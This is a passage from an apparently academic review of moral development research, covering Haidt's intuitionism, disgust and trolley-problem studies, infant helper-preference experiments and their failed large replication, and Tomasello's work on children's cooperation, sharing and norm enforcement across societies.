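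Haidt took this as a sign that people usually form a moral judgement first and reason afterwards, more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge seeking the truth. His social intuitionist model has six links. Suppose Anna hears that Robert broke off his engagement by text message, and she talks to Ben about it.

1. **Intuitive judgement.** Anna immediately feels that Robert behaved badly.
2. **Post hoc reasoning.** When Ben asks why, she looks for arguments to support what she already thinks.
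3. **Reasoned persuasion.** She gives Ben her arguments. They work if they give him a new intuition, for instance by getting him to picture the fiancée reading the message.
4. **Social persuasion.** Ben may also come to agree simply because Anna is his friend.
5. **Reasoned judgement.** Occasionally, Anna might reason her way to a conclusion that goes against her first feeling. Haidt thinks few people except philosophers often do this, and that the feeling may persist anyway.
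6. **Private reflection.** Anna might imagine being Robert, which gives her a second intuition that competes with the first. She then goes with the stronger one or uses a principle to choose between them.

Haidt thinks that the first four links account for most moral judgement. So reasoning does have effects in his model, but mostly on other people. He also says that intuition is a kind of cognition, so he isn't simply setting emotion against thought.

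Haidt uses the model to explain the results of moral interviews differently. When a stranger challenges every answer, people have to reason far more than they would among friends, so the interviewer may conclude that moral judgement is mostly reasoning. Haidt also reinterprets Turiel and Wainryb's finding that students who opposed abortion tended to think that it harmed an unborn child. He suggests that they may have disliked abortion first and adopted the belief to justify their dislike.

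Adults do sometimes make a moral judgement first and find reasons for it afterwards. Rottman and Young cite an experiment in which people who had been led to think capital punishment was wrong became more likely to believe that it doesn't deter crime. In another, researchers tricked people into thinking they had expressed the opposite of their real opinion on issues such as government surveillance, and many then argued for that opposite opinion. But neither experiment shows that reasons rarely lead to judgements. Haidt himself presented his model as a plausible alternative, since much of his evidence came from research on subjects other than morality.

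### How a child would acquire intuitions

Haidt thinks many moral intuitions are partly built in, so for him the main question about development is how they emerge in a child. He relies on the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who argued that children everywhere come to understand four kinds of relationship in the same order: sharing with those close to them, rank, equality, and exchange in proportion to value. Western parents urge children to play fairly for years with little effect. Then, at about four, children start to insist on equal treatment, even where nobody has encouraged it and it isn't appropriate. Haidt thought this looked more like a maturing ability than the result of teaching.

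More recent research makes the change look less sudden. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which infants averaging 15 months expected people to divide things equally. The first signs of this expectation appeared at about nine months. Expecting equal shares is much less than demanding them, but it suggests that some sense of fairness develops before the age of four. At about four, many children also start spending their days with other children their age, which gives them new reasons to care about equal treatment.

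Haidt described three ways in which culture shapes the intuitions children start with. One is that children may lose intuitions their society doesn't use, as babies stop hearing differences between sounds that their language doesn't distinguish. Another is that they learn by taking part in everyday customs. Children in Orissa, India, learn when to take off their shoes, who may enter which part of a temple, and that the head is pure and the feet are not. When they later hear religious ideas about purity, these already seem obviously true.

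The third influence is other children. Haidt cites a study by Yasuko Minoura of Japanese children who moved to California for their fathers' jobs. Those who spent a few years there between ages 9 and 15 came to feel about friendship much as Americans did. Older arrivals could state the American norms but didn't feel them.

Haidt's theory explains well how a rule can seem self-evident to people who cannot say why they hold it, and it fits the people in Bhubaneswar who condemned a widow for eating fish. It is less complete as a theory of development. Minoura studied how people treat their friends, which is only partly a moral matter. Haidt offers an analogy with language for the loss of intuitions, but testing this directly would require finding young children with moral intuitions that older members of their society no longer have.

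### Are people really dumbfounded?

Haidt used the term "morally dumbfounded" for people who keep a judgement after running out of reasons for it. His main evidence was an unpublished study that he wrote up in 2000 with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. An interviewer argued against whatever reasons students gave for their judgements. The students were more likely to admit that they could not explain their judgement of Julie and Mark than their judgement of Heinz.

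Haidt also predicted that distracting people would make their reasons worse without changing their judgements. According to *Moral Dumbfounding*, he and Björklund later reported that, as predicted, extra mental work made people more dumbfounded but did not affect their judgements or how easily the interviewer could persuade them.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, replied that participants had good reasons, which the interviewers had ruled out. In the story, nobody is harmed, but most people did not believe this. Someone who thinks that sex between siblings is likely to damage them or their family has a reason to condemn it, even when told that no harm occurred. Other participants appealed to a norm against incest itself.

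Royzman and colleagues tested 53 people and excluded everyone who doubted that the act was harmless or appealed to such a norm. Of the 14 who remained, only three disapproved of Julie and Mark, and only one continued to disapprove without giving a reason. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) also argue that reasons explain such disapproval. A person can accept that an act caused no harm and still have a reason to condemn it, since driving home drunk is wrong whether or not you hit anybody.

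Cillian McHugh and his colleagues objected that people may agree with a reason when a researcher offers it, even though it played no part in their judgement. This is possible, and Haidt's model predicts it, but it also makes dumbfounding weaker evidence for the model. If people who give reasons may be rationalising, and people who give none may have reasons that the interviewer dismissed, these interviews can't show what caused the judgement.

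Interviews of this kind would tell us even less about preschoolers, who often can't put their reasons into words.

### Disgust and the severity of judgements

Researchers can test more directly whether feelings cause judgements by changing only the feeling. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people and told them to feel disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". When a story contained their word, they condemned the people in it more severely. Some even disapproved of Dan, a student in one story who picked interesting topics for discussion, and one said he seemed to be "up to something".

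In 2008, Simone Schnall and her colleagues reported that people judged others more harshly near a foul smell. In 2011, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz found that people also judged others more harshly after a bitter drink.

In 2015, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. On average, disgust made judgements slightly harsher (d = 0.11), and tastes and smells had the largest effects. But the effect disappeared (d = −0.01) when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Such corrections are rough, so this result was not conclusive. In 2020, 11 research teams repeated the bitter-drink experiment with 1,137 participants, compared with 57 in the original, and found no reliable effect.

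Few researchers had tried this with young children before *Scents of right and wrong*, in which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 36 Chinese undergraduates and 93 children aged three to six. Each participant came three times, two weeks apart, and sat near an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or plain water. They then rated how wrong it was to do things like step on a kitten's tail, meant as an example of harm, or drink urine, meant as an example of impurity.

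The students judged harm more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry smell (d = 0.41). Neither smell made a reliable difference compared with water, and judgements about purity did not change reliably. If disgust had a special connection with purity, the fishy smell should have affected those judgements most.

Among the children, only the four- to five-year-olds seemed to react to the smell. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average rating of harm was 3.58 with the fishy smell and 3.32 with water. The averages for purity were 3.43 and 3.20. Li and colleagues suggest that younger children don't find the smell unpleasant enough, while older ones are better at ignoring a feeling unrelated to the story.

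The evidence for this idea is thin. The group had only 28 children. The researchers made 18 comparisons between smells across the three age groups, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance, and they found two. The statistics are also puzzling, because the fishy smell raised the ratings of harm and purity by almost the same amount, yet the analysis found no overall effect of smell and a significant difference between harm and purity. Li and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and it needs a much larger replication before it can support a theory of development.

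### Greene's two processes

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene gave reasoning a larger role than Haidt did. He studied how people respond to two versions of the trolley problem. In one, a runaway train will kill five people unless you pull a switch that diverts it towards one person. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the train's path. Most people say you may pull the switch but may not push the man, although both actions sacrifice one person to save five.

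Greene's dual-process theory attributes the difference between the switch and footbridge cases to two ways of thinking that can conflict. The thought of pushing someone triggers a quick emotional reaction against it. Working out that one death is better than five takes slower, more deliberate reasoning. The switch provokes less emotion, so people usually follow the reasoning. In a 2001 study, Greene's team found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. In 2008, they found that a distracting task slowed people down when they approved of sacrificing someone to save more lives, but not when they disapproved.

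Young children seem to make the same distinction. Rottman and Young report that Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian (2010) gave three- to five-year-olds simplified versions of the two cases, and the children's answers followed the adult pattern. Rottman and Young regard this as a sign of innate moral principles, such as a rule that harming someone by physical contact is worse. The answers would also fit Greene's account if the emotional reaction develops early.

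A more distinctive prediction of the dual-process theory is that judgements change as children get better at controlling their first reactions. In the training study with stories about accidents, children judged mainly by intention after they learned to be wary of their first response, which fits this prediction. In 2012, Jean Decety and two colleagues showed 126 people aged 4 to 37 scenes of accidental and deliberate harm. Younger participants felt sadder for the victims and had more activity in areas such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Older participants had more activity in a part of the frontal cortex that helps to combine feelings with other information.

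However, participants of all ages thought deliberate harm was equally wrong. Their ratings of the punishment and the person's malice did change with age. The balance between feeling and reflection may therefore change considerably during childhood without changing the basic judgement that it is wrong to hurt people on purpose.

### Five moral foundations

Haidt's model included little detail about which intuitions children are born with. He and Craig Joseph began to fill this gap in 2004 with what became moral foundations theory. Its best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each is supposed to have helped our ancestors with a recurring problem. For example, purity may have developed from the disgust that kept people away from sources of disease.

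The theory holds that evolution provides a "first draft" of the moral mind, which experience then revises. "Innate" here means organised before experience, so culture can still change a foundation a great deal. This flexibility lets the theory explain why Americans and Indians disagree about purity, but also makes it hard to test. A concern that children show early fits the theory as part of the first draft, but one they show late or not at all also fits, because culture may have revised it.

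Ramezani and colleagues studied moral language in recorded conversations containing about 385,000 utterances by English-speaking children, mostly aged one to six, and 626,000 by their adult caregivers. A program searched the utterances for about 2,000 moral words listed in a dictionary. The researchers trained the program on people's judgements of whether a sample of the utterances were about morality, so that it could distinguish "fair" meaning just from "fair" meaning a fairground.

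Words about care and harm made up more than 95 per cent of children's moral language at age one. Words about authority reached 5 per cent by age five, and words about fairness had passed 10 per cent by age six. Words about loyalty never exceeded 2 per cent. Children often called things dirty, but nearly always meant that the things needed cleaning. Children complained about cheating more than adults did, and adults talked more about fairness.

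This order is roughly what one would expect if concern for individuals develops before concern for groups. But it doesn't show that either is innate, and Ramezani and colleagues do not claim that it does. The adults emphasised similar topics, so the children may have been following their example. One-year-olds also have many practical reasons to say "help" and few to say "betray", and a child who wants help getting up isn't making a moral judgement. (The recordings are also all in English, and Haidt's theory is about everyone.)

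The age at which a foundation seems to appear also depends on the method. Ramezani and colleagues mention observations of children as young as 16 months who expected their mothers to forbid certain acts, which might be an early sign of respect for authority. They also describe a study of four-, six- and eight-year-olds in which only the oldest felt disgust at moral violations. An innate link between disgust and moral purity could mature this late, but by that age children have also had years to learn the connection from adults.

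Moral foundations theory is more convincing as a description of what people moralise, which for many includes loyalty, obedience and purity as well as harm and fairness, than as an account of how these concerns originate. The evidence from children does not show whether they begin as five separate innate systems.

### Quick judgements that began as reasons

Haidt's critics accept that people often judge quickly, but deny that this makes reasoning unimportant. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine argues, much as Turiel did, that earlier reasoning can shape a person's automatic reactions. She adds that people can sometimes interrupt those reactions.

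Haidt accepts some of this. He praises the democratic schools that Kohlberg set up, and suggests that years of practice and explicit discussion could have tuned students' intuitions about justice. He would still say that moral development comes mainly from arguments with other people. But Piaget and Kohlberg also thought children develop by arguing with each other, so on this point they are closer to Haidt than his contrast between reason and intuition suggests.

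The best evidence for reasoning in young children is that their judgements change when the relevant facts do. Haidt says that one sign of post hoc reasoning is a judgement that hardly changes when the story changes a lot. By that test, the children who accepted hitting an animal that enjoys being hit were not rationalising. Rottman and Young also describe a 1985 study in which Smetana told preschoolers about unfamiliar actions. The children usually judged an action wrong if it made someone cry, but not if it was merely forbidden. Because they had never heard of these actions, they could not have had ready-made intuitions about them, and must have used what Smetana told them about the effects.

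An intuitionist can fairly answer that the picture of a crying child simply triggered sympathy, and these studies cannot rule that out. But if the feeling of the child making the judgement depends on what she understands about the action, then feeling and understanding are both part of the explanation.

Children can also reach conclusions that their families don't share. Karen Hussar and Paul Harris studied children who had decided to become vegetarians although their parents ate meat. The children said they didn't want animals to suffer, but they did not condemn everyone else who ate meat. Sympathy for animals may well have come first, but the children still had to connect it with the food on their plates while their families set the opposite example. In Haidt's model, this is possible but unusual.

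### What emotion does in moral judgement

It is fairly clear that emotion often accompanies moral judgement. Three-year-olds' pupils respond when someone destroys another person's artwork, and adults can feel disgust before they finish reading the story of Julie and Mark. But this does not show that the emotion produces the judgement, just as feeling fear while believing that a bridge is about to collapse does not show that the fear produced the belief.

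There is also some evidence that emotion influences judgement, but its source matters. Feelings unrelated to the act, such as disgust at a bad smell, seem to have little or no effect on adults' judgements, and we do not know whether they affect children's. Feelings about the act itself are more likely to matter. For example, a girl who is upset by a boy's crying may notice that he is hurt and take it more seriously. The effect of such feelings is much harder to test, because a boy who cries harder may upset the girl more but also gives her a better reason to think he is hurt.

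Research on psychopathic offenders does not show that every moral judgement requires emotion, which is the strongest claim about emotion's role. Many of these offenders can identify moral wrongs, and adults can apply a familiar principle to a tax law without feeling much. Emotion could still be necessary for acquiring moral concepts.

Haidt mentions a 1999 study in which Steven Anderson and his colleagues examined only two adults, both of whom had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic intelligence but lied, stole and showed little remorse, and they reasoned poorly about moral problems. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but can usually still explain what is right. Perhaps people injured as adults had already learned this while their emotions were working normally, and the two injured as infants never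 had the chance. But the early damage may also have impaired other abilities that children need to learn rules, such as foreseeing the consequences of their actions.

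## Whether infants prefer those who help, from 2007

Most of the evidence for moral intuitions comes from adults, who have had decades to learn them. If some of these intuitions are innate, signs of them might appear before children can talk. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported what looked like such a sign in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007).

Researchers showed six- and ten-month-olds a puppet show in which a wooden circle with googly eyes kept trying and failing to climb a steep hill. Sometimes a helper, such as a triangle, pushed it up to the top. At other times a hinderer, such as a square, pushed it back down. The researchers repeated the show until the infant began to lose interest, then let the infant choose between the helper and the hinderer. All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If infants chose at random,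 all 12 in a group would choose the helper only about once in 4,000 experiments.

To check whether infants just like things that push upwards, the researchers showed other infants the same shapes pushing a lifeless object up or down the hill. These infants had no clear preference, so the climber's apparent wish to reach the top seemed to matter.

The ten-month-olds also looked longer when the climber later approached the hinderer than when it approached the helper, as if this surprised them. The six-month-olds did not, although they preferred the helper themselves. They seem to have formed their own preference without expecting the climber to share it.

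### Why psychologists inferred a moral core

The infants were responding to how strangers treated each other, and had nothing to gain from the climber's success. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom thought this gave the infants' choices "(at least) one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", in a passage quoted by Goldman in *Origins of morality puppet show style*. The infants were also too young for anyone to have taught them a rule about helping. If they were gradually learning the preference, it might have been weaker at six months than at ten, but it was not.

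In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013), Hamlin argued that humans have an innate moral core, a built-in sense of which acts are right and wrong. She thought this core would stay largely intact for life and limit how later experience could shape a person's morality. An evolutionary argument for this is that cooperation is risky for anyone who can't tell good partners from bad ones, so natural selection could have favoured an ability to do so from early on.

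However, an early preference isn't necessarily innate, since a six-month-old may already have learned to like people who help others get what they want.

### Helping or bouncing

Damian Scarf and three colleagues suggested a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association* (2012). In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, but not when the hinderer pushed it to the bottom. Infants might enjoy the bouncing and reach for whichever shape they associate with it. Scarf's team changed where the climber bounced. Infants chose the helper when the climber bounced at the top and the hinderer when the climber bounced at the bottom.

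Hamlin replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (2015) that Scarf's infants may not have understood that the climber was trying to reach the top, in which case they had no reason to regard pushing it up as help. In her version, the climber's pupils always pointed uphill. Its speed varied so that going up looked more deliberate than coming down, and it never moved on its own at the end. Infants then preferred the helper again.

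Later research supports this part of Hamlin's reply. Woo and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments, reported in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, comparing how infants and toddlers reacted to two helpers. The infants and toddlers evaluated the helpers differently, in line with what children their age understand about using one action as a means to another.

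But Hamlin's reply also made the effect look fragile, since it depended on details as small as the direction of a puppet's pupils. Scarf and colleagues added that Hamlin and Wynn's other puppet shows also included eye-catching events that might explain infants' choices. In one of these shows, a puppet tried to open a box to get a toy, and in 2011, 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped it. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat this result, the first time following the original method as closely as they could, and found no preference.

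### About two infants in three

A meta-analysis by Margoni and Surian (2017), *Infants' Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, combined 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies, with 1,244 participants aged 4 to 32 months. On average, 68 per cent chose the character who had helped, shared fairly or otherwise behaved well. Older children were no more likely to do so than younger ones.

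The published studies reported larger preferences than the unpublished ones (70 per cent against 64), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Margoni and Surian then used the asymmetry in the results to estimate how many studies with weaker results were missing. After adjusting for 11 such studies, they put the true figure at 64 per cent, with a margin of four or five points.

Margoni and Surian had other reasons for caution. Hamlin and her collaborators had produced about half the results and found an average preference of 71 per cent, while other researchers found 64 per cent, though Hamlin's group also supplied unpublished studies that found no preference. Of the 24 results from groups of exactly 16 infants, eight had 12 infants choosing the good character, which is the smallest majority that counts as significant on the most lenient of the usual tests. If 71 per cent of infants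 really preferred that character, we would expect about five such results. Three extra are not strong evidence by themselves, but they fit Margoni and Surian's suspicion that researchers had left weaker results unpublished.

The size of the preference also depended on what the characters did. Infants chose a character who gave things over one who took them 77 per cent of the time, but a helper over a hinderer only 63 per cent of the time. Watching a live show rather than a film made no reliable difference.

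### Thirty-seven laboratories repeat the experiment

A meta-analysis cannot fully correct for missing studies, so the hill experiment needed a large new test. ManyBabies, a collaboration in which infant laboratories run the same study, carried one out. The researchers settled their methods and main analyses in advance. Hamlin was one of them, so it would be hard to dismiss the project as the work of people unfamiliar with her procedure.

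Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. The infants were five and a half to ten and a half months old. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Of those who saw a lifeless object instead, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per cent, and the two figures did not differ reliably from each other.

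This is much stronger evidence than a null result from a small study. If about half of the 567 infants saw the climber, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points either way. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a true preference of 64 per cent among infants like these, and even harder to reconcile with the near-unanimous choices of 2007.

One possible explanation is that some infants had not watched long enough to take in the story. The original report seemed to support this, because infants who had lost interest in the show, which suggests they had taken it in, chose the helper or the upward-pushing character slightly more often than the other infants did (53.29 per cent against 49.21). But Lucca and colleagues later corrected the analysis. The difference they had reported for both versions of the show applied only to infants who saw the lifeless object. Across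 both versions, there was no reliable difference, although the data were only about 1.7 times as likely if attention made no difference as if it did. The correction therefore removes the support for this explanation but does not rule it out.

The researchers also left out 451 infants, or 44 per cent of those they tested. Infant studies usually lose some participants, because babies cry, fall asleep or refuse to choose. For the missing data to support the original finding, the excluded infants would need to have preferred helpers much more strongly than those who stayed.

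Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, develops later, or does not exist. Their experiment can't establish which is true. It tested only one puppet show, and infants may respond differently to others, such as those where one character gives a toy and another takes it away. But the evidence from those shows comes largely from the same kind of small studies, and not all of their results have replicated well either.

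Infants might also tell helpers from hinderers without preferring to reach for either. In 2025, researchers recorded infants' brain activity during a version of the box show. A signal associated with social perception was stronger in response to hinderers than to helpers, but the researchers found no sign that the infants were more inclined to approach one than the other.

The result doesn't refute nativism in general, because an innate ability can develop late, as adult teeth do. But a nativist who says that the preference appears at 12 or 18 months gives up much of what made the 2007 experiment persuasive. By then a child has spent many more months being helped, obstructed and told off, which makes the preference easier to explain by learning.

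The result also doesn't prove Scarf right about the bouncing. He and Hamlin disagreed about why infants preferred the helper, but infants in the replication showed no such preference.

The replication weakens the argument that preschoolers' focus on outcomes is only a temporary dip in attention to intentions. That argument relies partly on studies in which infants preferred a puppet that tried to help and failed over one that tried to hinder. If infants do not reliably prefer successful helpers, those studies need large replications too.

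### Expecting equal shares

Studies of infants' ideas about fairness provide separate evidence, much of it based on how long infants look at an event. Researchers assume that infants look longer at events they did not expect. Margoni and Surian describe several studies in which infants in their second year expected a person to divide things equally between equally deserving recipients. When one recipient had earned more, infants expected that recipient to get more.

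These expectations are more specific than a liking for nice characters. An infant who simply preferred equal piles would have no reason to expect unequal shares after unequal work. But expecting an equal division is different from thinking that people *ought* to divide things equally. A baby may also look longer at a ball that seems to hang in the air, so longer looking times don't necessarily show disapproval.

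Researchers have also asked whether infants prefer people who share fairly. In Margoni and Surian's meta-analysis, an average of 69 per cent of infants chose the fair character, but this average comes from only 12 results. The ManyBabies study did not test fairness.

There is some evidence that children connect fairness with helping. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) reviews studies of children between 14 and 30 months who had watched someone help or hinder another character. The children usually expected people to divide things equally, but tended to drop this expectation for someone who had behaved badly, even when the recipients were new. This suggests that they had learned something about that person that they could apply to a different situation.

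### From preferring a helper to judging an act

If a future study found a reliable preference for helpers, psychologists would still need to show that it was an early form of moral judgement and not just a liking for useful allies. The 2007 paper itself described the skill as telling friends from foes.

Margoni and Surian list features that would make a moral interpretation of the preference more plausible. It should apply to agents and not to objects, and to strangers who have done nothing for the infant. It should also depend on what a character intends or knows, and be connected with ideas about reward and punishment. They thought infant studies had found evidence of all these features, though they wrote before the ManyBabies replication.

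In one study of punishment, eight-month-olds preferred a character who hindered a puppet that had itself behaved badly. If infants only wanted kind allies, they should have avoided the character who hindered. But Scarf and colleagues thought simple associations could also explain this result. People can also be pleased to see someone they dislike get into trouble without thinking about justice.

Infants may also understand helping as a sign of a relationship. A father who pushes his daughter up a climbing frame probably loves her, but we can't tell from this whether he would help anyone else. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* points out that earlier experiments often could not separate the two interpretations. In one, infants took renewed interest when a character who had been helping someone began to hinder the same individual. They may have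 thought the character had turned out to be mean, or that the two had fallen out.

To judge character, an infant would also have to evaluate people who sometimes behave well and sometimes badly, as everyone does. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that infants looked more at helpers but did not reliably evaluate inconsistent characters.

These experiments don't show that infants think the hinderer *should* have acted differently. Margoni and Surian acknowledge that researchers had not investigated whether infants reason about obligations. By age two and a half, some children object when a puppet hurts someone. This is better evidence of a norm than reaching for a different puppet, because the child is trying to correct the behaviour.

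It would also help to know whether infants who prefer helpers go on to make clearer moral judgements as children. Smetana and colleagues compared preferences with explicit judgements only from age two. Researchers could follow infants from the puppet show to Turiel's questions at age four. They would first need to know that infants who choose the helper would do so again the following week, since a choice that changes from week to week could hardly predict anything three years later.

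## Cooperation, shared norms and culture, from 2006

The infants in the puppet experiments could only watch characters help and hinder each other. From 2006, Felix Warneken, Michael Tomasello and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig studied slightly older children who could help someone themselves, work with a partner, or object when somebody broke a rule.

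Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months with ten tasks in which a man they had just met ran into a problem. In one, he dropped a marker and could not reach it. In another, he tried to put magazines into a cabinet and bumped into its closed doors. Each infant saw five of the problems and control versions of the other five. In the control versions, much the same thing happened but the man didn't need help, as when he threw the marker on the floor on purpose.

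In six of the ten tasks, infants performed the helpful action more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't, and 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once. They took about five seconds on average to help. In 84 per cent of cases they helped before he had looked at them or said anything, and nobody praised or rewarded them. They fetched the marker less often when he had thrown it away, so they were not just fetching things for fun.

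Three young chimpanzees raised by people also helped their caretaker, but only by handing her things she was reaching for. Some willingness to help may therefore be older than our species. Tomasello thinks that human morality grew out of working together, which chimpanzees do much less than humans.

### From partners to groups

Tomasello set out his theory in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016). It begins with shared intentionality, the ability to form joint goals and a sense of "we" with others.

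In a 2006 study by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello, an adult played games with children aged 18 to 24 months and stopped partway through. The games were like one in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Study videos*, in which a toddler and an adult hold up a small trampoline between them to bounce a block. All the children tried at least once to get the adult to start again. None of the three chimpanzees tested did this when a partner stopped. Tomasello explains this by saying that the children thought of the game as something "we" were doing, so the adult had stopped doing his part. But a child might also have learned that the fun returns when she gets an adult's attention.

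In Tomasello's account, joint goals lead to commitment and fairness. Suppose two children, Anna and Ben, take turns pushing each other on a swing. Neither can have a good swing alone, and each can see that the other's part matters as much as their own. When Ben has pushed Anna for a while, she owes him a push, and he can complain if she walks off. Tomasello thinks early humans became partners like this when they had to find food together. Anyone who took more than a fair share would have had trouble finding a partner next time.

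At this point Anna's obligation is only to Ben. Norms that bind everyone come from belonging to a group. As human groups grew, people had to cooperate with members they hardly knew, which they could do because they all expected the same things of each other. The obligation changes from "you owe me a push" to "we take turns here", which applies to a child new to the playground and to Anna even when she would rather not take turns. Tomasello thinks children go through a similar sequence. They form joint goals with a partner in their second year, and at about three they start to hold people in general to the norms of their group.

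### Sharing the marbles

If fairness begins with partners, young children should share more equally after working together than at other times. Three- and four-year-olds usually keep most of a windfall for themselves. Hamann, Warneken and colleagues tested whether working together changes this in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (2011).

In one experiment, two children stood at opposite ends of a long board holding marbles that they could use in another game. They had to pull a rope at the same time to bring the marbles within reach. As the board moved, one marble rolled across, leaving one child with three and the other with one. In a comparison condition, the children walked in and found the marbles already divided three to one. The child with three gave one away more often after the children had pulled together.

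Perhaps the lucky children felt that the extra marble had belonged to their partner, or that they should share because they had worked. A second study, with 144 children, tested these explanations. The marbles started in one pile, and some pairs worked side by side, each child pulling a separate rope. Three-year-olds still shared most often after joint work. Two-year-olds shared about equally often in every condition, although in the first study they had behaved like the three-year-olds.

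A lucky child might also share to make sure that her partner would pull again. To address this, Hamann and colleagues made it clear to 24 pairs of three-year-olds that they would play only once. After joint work, nine of 12 pairs (75 per cent) ended up with two marbles each, compared with three of 12 (25 per cent) after parallel work. With so few pairs, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But Warneken and colleagues (2011) also found that three-year-olds mostly shared equally after working together, even when one child could easily have taken everything.

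Twelve chimpanzees did a similar task with grapes, and collaboration made no difference to how they shared. When a lucky chimpanzee could tip an extra grape towards itself or its partner, it took the grape in 98 per cent of trials. When it could not get the grape itself, it passed the grape to its partner in only 17 per cent. This fits the idea that sharing the results of joint work is distinctively human. However, the children were dividing marbles and the chimpanzees were dividing food, which Warneken and Tomasello had earlier suggested might make chimpanzees more competitive.

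These results suggest that equality matters to children who work together much earlier than Piaget thought. But Piaget asked children to judge stories, and a three-year-old who has just pulled a rope with another child may know to split the marbles equally long before she can justify doing so.

### Children as enforcers

Children may follow a norm out of habit or to please adults, so following it is not enough to show that they understand it as binding on everyone. How they respond when someone else breaks the norm and they have nothing at stake is more informative.

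In 2008, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds a simple new game. A puppet then asked to join in and did something that was a mistake in the game. In control conditions, it did the same thing in a context where it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages criticised or corrected the puppet more often when it had made a mistake, and three-year-olds did so more explicitly. In experiments like this, they say things such as "No, it does not go like this!"

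Schmidt and three colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds needed very little evidence to infer a norm. The children saw an adult do something with an object once, and nothing she said or did suggested that this was the right way to use it. When a puppet used the object differently, children still protested. The researchers called this "promiscuous normativity", because the children seemed to find norms where there were none. This tendency could help a child learn her group's customs quickly, since nobody explains most of them, but it also means that she will sometimes enforce a rule that nobody else holds.

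Children treat harm differently from breaches of convention. In 2012, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that three-year-olds objected to harm whether the offender belonged to their own group or another, but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group. Children of this age can barely answer Turiel's questions, but they already seem to expect a convention to bind only the people who share it. In the 2026 study from Munich, protests against harm also developed differently from protests against breaches of convention.

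In Bandura's theory, a child learns from models and from other people's sanctions. In these experiments, she imposes the sanctions, and other children may learn from her. In Tomasello's theory, she is also a partner who has something to offer and a right to complain. This is closer to Piaget's view that justice develops between equals. But Piaget thought young children respect authority before they learn to cooperate as equals, whereas Tomasello thinks they cooperate with a partner before they accept the authority of the group.

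### Fairness in different societies

Most of these experiments took place in Germany. If children everywhere form partnerships but grow up with different norms, some kinds of fairness should appear in every society and others should vary.

In a study published in 2015, Peter Blake and his colleagues tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair could accept or reject a division of sweets. If she rejected it, neither child got anything. Some divisions gave her less than the other child (disadvantageous inequity), and others gave her more (advantageous inequity).

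By middle childhood, children in all seven societies rejected divisions that gave the other child more. Children in only three societies (Canada, the United States and Uganda) also came to reject divisions that favoured themselves, and they did so later. The first kind of refusal may have little to do with fairness, because a child who hates to see someone else get more will also refuse. The second kind is better evidence of a principle, because the child gives up a larger share to prevent inequality.

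In a 2013 study, Bailey House and his colleagues compared 326 children aged 3 to 14 with 120 adults from the same six societies, which included foragers, herders and city dwellers. When children could be generous without giving anything up, they became more generous with age, and societies differed little. When generosity meant giving something up, children in all six societies became less generous as they approached middle childhood. After that, the societies grew further apart as children in each began to behave more like its adults.

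This seems to be the effect of local norms, but children also grow into the same economic circumstances as the adults around them, and might share as much as those circumstances allow. In 2020, House and his colleagues studied the role of norms more directly in eight societies. Adults tended to share in the way other members of their society considered right. Children became more responsive to a new norm during middle childhood, as their sharing began to differ between societies. This responsiveness developed similarly in all eight.

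Children across societies also seem to correct each other. In a 2022 study, Patricia Kanngiesser and her colleagues taught a sorting game to 376 children aged five to eight in eight societies. Each then watched another child play. In every society, children intervened more often when the other child seemed to be breaking the rules than when the child was playing correctly, but societies differed in how often children intervened and how much they relied on words or gestures. Their interventions also predicted whether the other child would switch to their rule, so children may be helping to pass norms on.

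Research of this kind is better at finding differences than at explaining them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that psychologists need to study more communities and also to test explanations of how children acquire their moral views.

### Do children inherit a capacity for norms?

The 2020 study by House and colleagues could suggest that humans evolved a special capacity for norms, and that culture determines what those norms are. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich had proposed such a capacity in 2006. In their model, one innate mechanism detects a norm and infers what it requires. Another stores the norm and makes people want to follow it and to punish anyone who doesn't.

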